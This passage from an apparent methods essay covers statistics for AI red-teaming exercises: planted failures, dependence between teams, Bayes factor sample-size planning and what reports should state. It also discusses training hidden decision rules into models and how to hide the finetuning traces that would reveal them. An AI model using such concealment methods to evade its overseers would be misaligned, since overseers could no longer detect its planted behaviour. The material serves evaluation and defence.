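Organisers can also use planted failures to measure dependence between two teams. In an invented example, they plant 40 failures, and teams A and B each find 24, including 18 that both find. Each team then finds 6 that the other misses, and both miss 10, compared with an expected 6.4 if they were independent. B misses 40% of all the planted failures but 62.5% of the ones A misses. Because both teams miss 10 of the 40 failures, two clean reports would favour the absence of a failure by 4 to 1 (1 / 0.25),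 compared with 6.3 to 1 for independent teams.

The odds ratio is 18 × 10 / (6 × 6) = 5, and the flat-prior Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of dependence. In the free-search version of the running example, where the teams shared 12 findings and each found 8 that the other missed, using this odds ratio raises the estimated number of unfound jailbreaks from 5 to 27. With only 40 planted failures, however, the odds ratio is uncertain. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 20, which gives 7 to 105 unfound jailbreaks.

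Organisers can also use natural failures they already know about. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) asked models to find six known software bugs. An attempt counted as a success only if it identified the right location, cause, trigger and likely impact. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18. Known failures are realistic, but they may be easier to find than the ones nobody has found yet.

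### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an early test of error seeding, used 17 programs that different people had written for the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find overall, but both varied greatly in difficulty. A few planted errors corrected natural ones, so planted failures can change the failure population they are meant to measure.

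Later comparisons disagree about which kind of fault is harder to detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that small automatic changes to code were about as easy to detect as real faults, while faults planted by engineers were harder. But the real faults all came from one program and the hand-planted ones from seven others, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap in difficulty.

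*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, using AI models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while real bugs sit in code that an AI wrote to look right. This result is worrying for red teams because planted failures that are too easy to find would make the teams look better than they are.

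In *SWE-Synth* (2025), programmers could tell planted bugs from real ones only 55% of the time, but that doesn't show that the two kinds are equally hard to find. *DataTrace* (2026) found that planted faults in data systems belonged to different families from natural ones, although the ranking of the AI models that looked for them carried over between the two kinds. That gives some reason to trust planted failures more for comparing teams than for estimating a detection rate.

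To measure dependence, an exercise also needs planted failures that vary in difficulty as much as natural ones do. If all the planted failures are equally hard, two teams with no contact will look independent, even though their natural findings would overlap heavily. Organisers should therefore plant failures of several kinds and difficulties. As a partial check, they can compare how many teams found each planted failure with how many found each natural one, leaving out failures that nobody found.

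Each planted failure also has to work. Mahmud found that six supposed bugs were harmless quirks of the simulator, and these had produced half of the apparent misses. In a red-team exercise, a planted failure that didn't work would look like a blind spot shared by every team.

Training a weakness into a model can also damage it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. These models scored less than half as well as the original model on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Red teams might notice the odd behaviour and search near it.

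*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately and prefer to blend the altered model with the original. Switching off part of a separate safeguard avoids the traces that finetuning leaves, but it can plant only failures of that safeguard.

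### How many attacks are enough

Organisers can estimate before the exercise how often it will give a useful answer. Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Bayes factor design analysis*, set out a method for this, and Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, explain the steps. For two red teams, an analyst would:

1. choose a true odds ratio, starting with 1 for independence;
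2. generate results for 100 attacks with that odds ratio and realistic success rates;
3. calculate the Bayes factor exactly as for real data;
4. repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the Bayes factor favours the right hypothesis, favours the wrong one or stays inconclusive;
5. do the same for several odds ratios above 1.

If each team's total is fixed at 20 successes, we can calculate the frequencies that such a simulation would approach. Only the number of shared successes, k, then varies, with probability proportional to C(20, k) × C(80, 20 − k) × (odds ratio)ᵏ. In the table, we use the flat-prior formula and treat a Bayes factor above 3 as favouring dependence and one below 1/3 as favouring independence. For the rows with 1,000 attacks, we assume 200 successes per team.

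| Attacks | True odds ratio | Favours dependence | Inconclusive | Favours independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 3 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 5 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 13.5 | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 33% | 36% | 32% |

A list of 100 attacks is enough to detect dependence as strong as in the running example, but not an odds ratio of 3, for which the Bayes factor would mislead the analyst 16% of the time. A stricter threshold makes misleading results less frequent but independence harder to confirm. With these totals, the evidence for independence cannot exceed about 4 to 1, so an organiser who requires 6 to 1 should know beforehand that 100 attacks are not enough.

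Confirming a null hypothesis, such as independence, takes a lot of data in other fields too. In one design from *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023), the evidence was inconclusive 94% of the time when the null hypothesis was true and 21% when the alternative was true. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit of whether doctors and a language model make errors on the same cases. The doctors record their judgments before seeing the model's, and the hospital sets its limit on shared errors in advance. In its worked example, a doctor and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000.

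The simulation should also use realistic success rates. If each team succeeds on only 2 of 100 attacks and the true odds ratio is 13.5, the teams share no successes about 63% of the time. When that happens, the flat-prior formula favours independence by about 17 to 1, as in the earlier example with 2 successes each, even though their findings are strongly dependent. The simulation would reveal this problem before anyone spends money on the exercise. The remedy is to choose a better prior and include more attacks that sometimes work.

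To plan the eight-team layout, an analyst would simulate the whole grid, varying attack difficulty under both hypotheses but including the toolkit-by-attack effect under only one. *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Pawel and Held, 2024) gives formulas that avoid simulation, but they rely on a normal approximation that may be poor when successes are rare.

Organisers can also add attacks in batches and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Stefan and colleagues note that a Bayes factor can be interpreted the same way under such a rule. The analyst still needs to simulate the rule, because a run of unusual early results can end the exercise with the wrong conclusion.

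### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim that several teams' findings are independent:

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Sources | Each team's tools, attacker models, prompt collections and contractors, and whether the team chose them |
| Attempts | The number of tries on each attack, with separate codes for failed, unscored and untried |
| Contact | What each team knew about the others' work, and when it learned it |
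| Matching | The rule for treating two jailbreaks as one, and how often two people applying it agreed |
| Priors | The exact hypotheses, the priors, and the Bayes factor under at least one other reasonable prior |
| Baselines | The result given only the teams' success rates, and the result given difficulty ratings made beforehand |

The report should state the baseline, because changing it can reverse the conclusion, as it did in the running example. It should also state the unit used for each count and the judge's error rates. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labelled responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

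Any estimate of unfound failures should come with the planted-failure results, because Theodoro found that such estimates can fail without visible signs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, sets a minimum and a full-credit level for each of its 28 criteria. Two levels would also suit red teams, since a small contractor could meet the minimum without publishing everything.

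### What the exercise costs

Random assignment will give some teams worse tools than they would have chosen. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, the investigator identified the planted behaviour in 58% of runs with the best tool and 35.5% with only ordinary chat. A team that lost access to such a tool might make about 39% fewer discoveries. Letting teams use any tools in the last part of free search should recover some of those discoveries, if the organisers leave enough time for it. The shared list also means that eight teams spend time on the same 100 attacks when they could be looking in eight different places.

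For a single urgent release, it probably makes more sense to let good teams use their best methods and make only modest claims about independence. The full exercise is easier to justify for a developer or government institute that hires the same teams repeatedly and wants to combine the evidence from their clean reports.

Full attack logs are dangerous to share because they contain working jailbreaks, and even failed attempts may work on weaker models. Removing the exact wording may not be enough, since Timm and colleagues built most of their attacks by adapting publicly described techniques. They gave unredacted transcripts only to the affected developers.

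Calculating the Bayes factor for a shared test set doesn't require the prompts. Organisers can publish the grid of results with coded labels for the attacks, techniques and difficulty ratings, and let a trusted outsider check the scoring against the full logs. Matching free-search findings does require the prompts, so the same outsider would have to do that privately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators state whether any redactions matter to their conclusions, which would help readers who can't see the logs.
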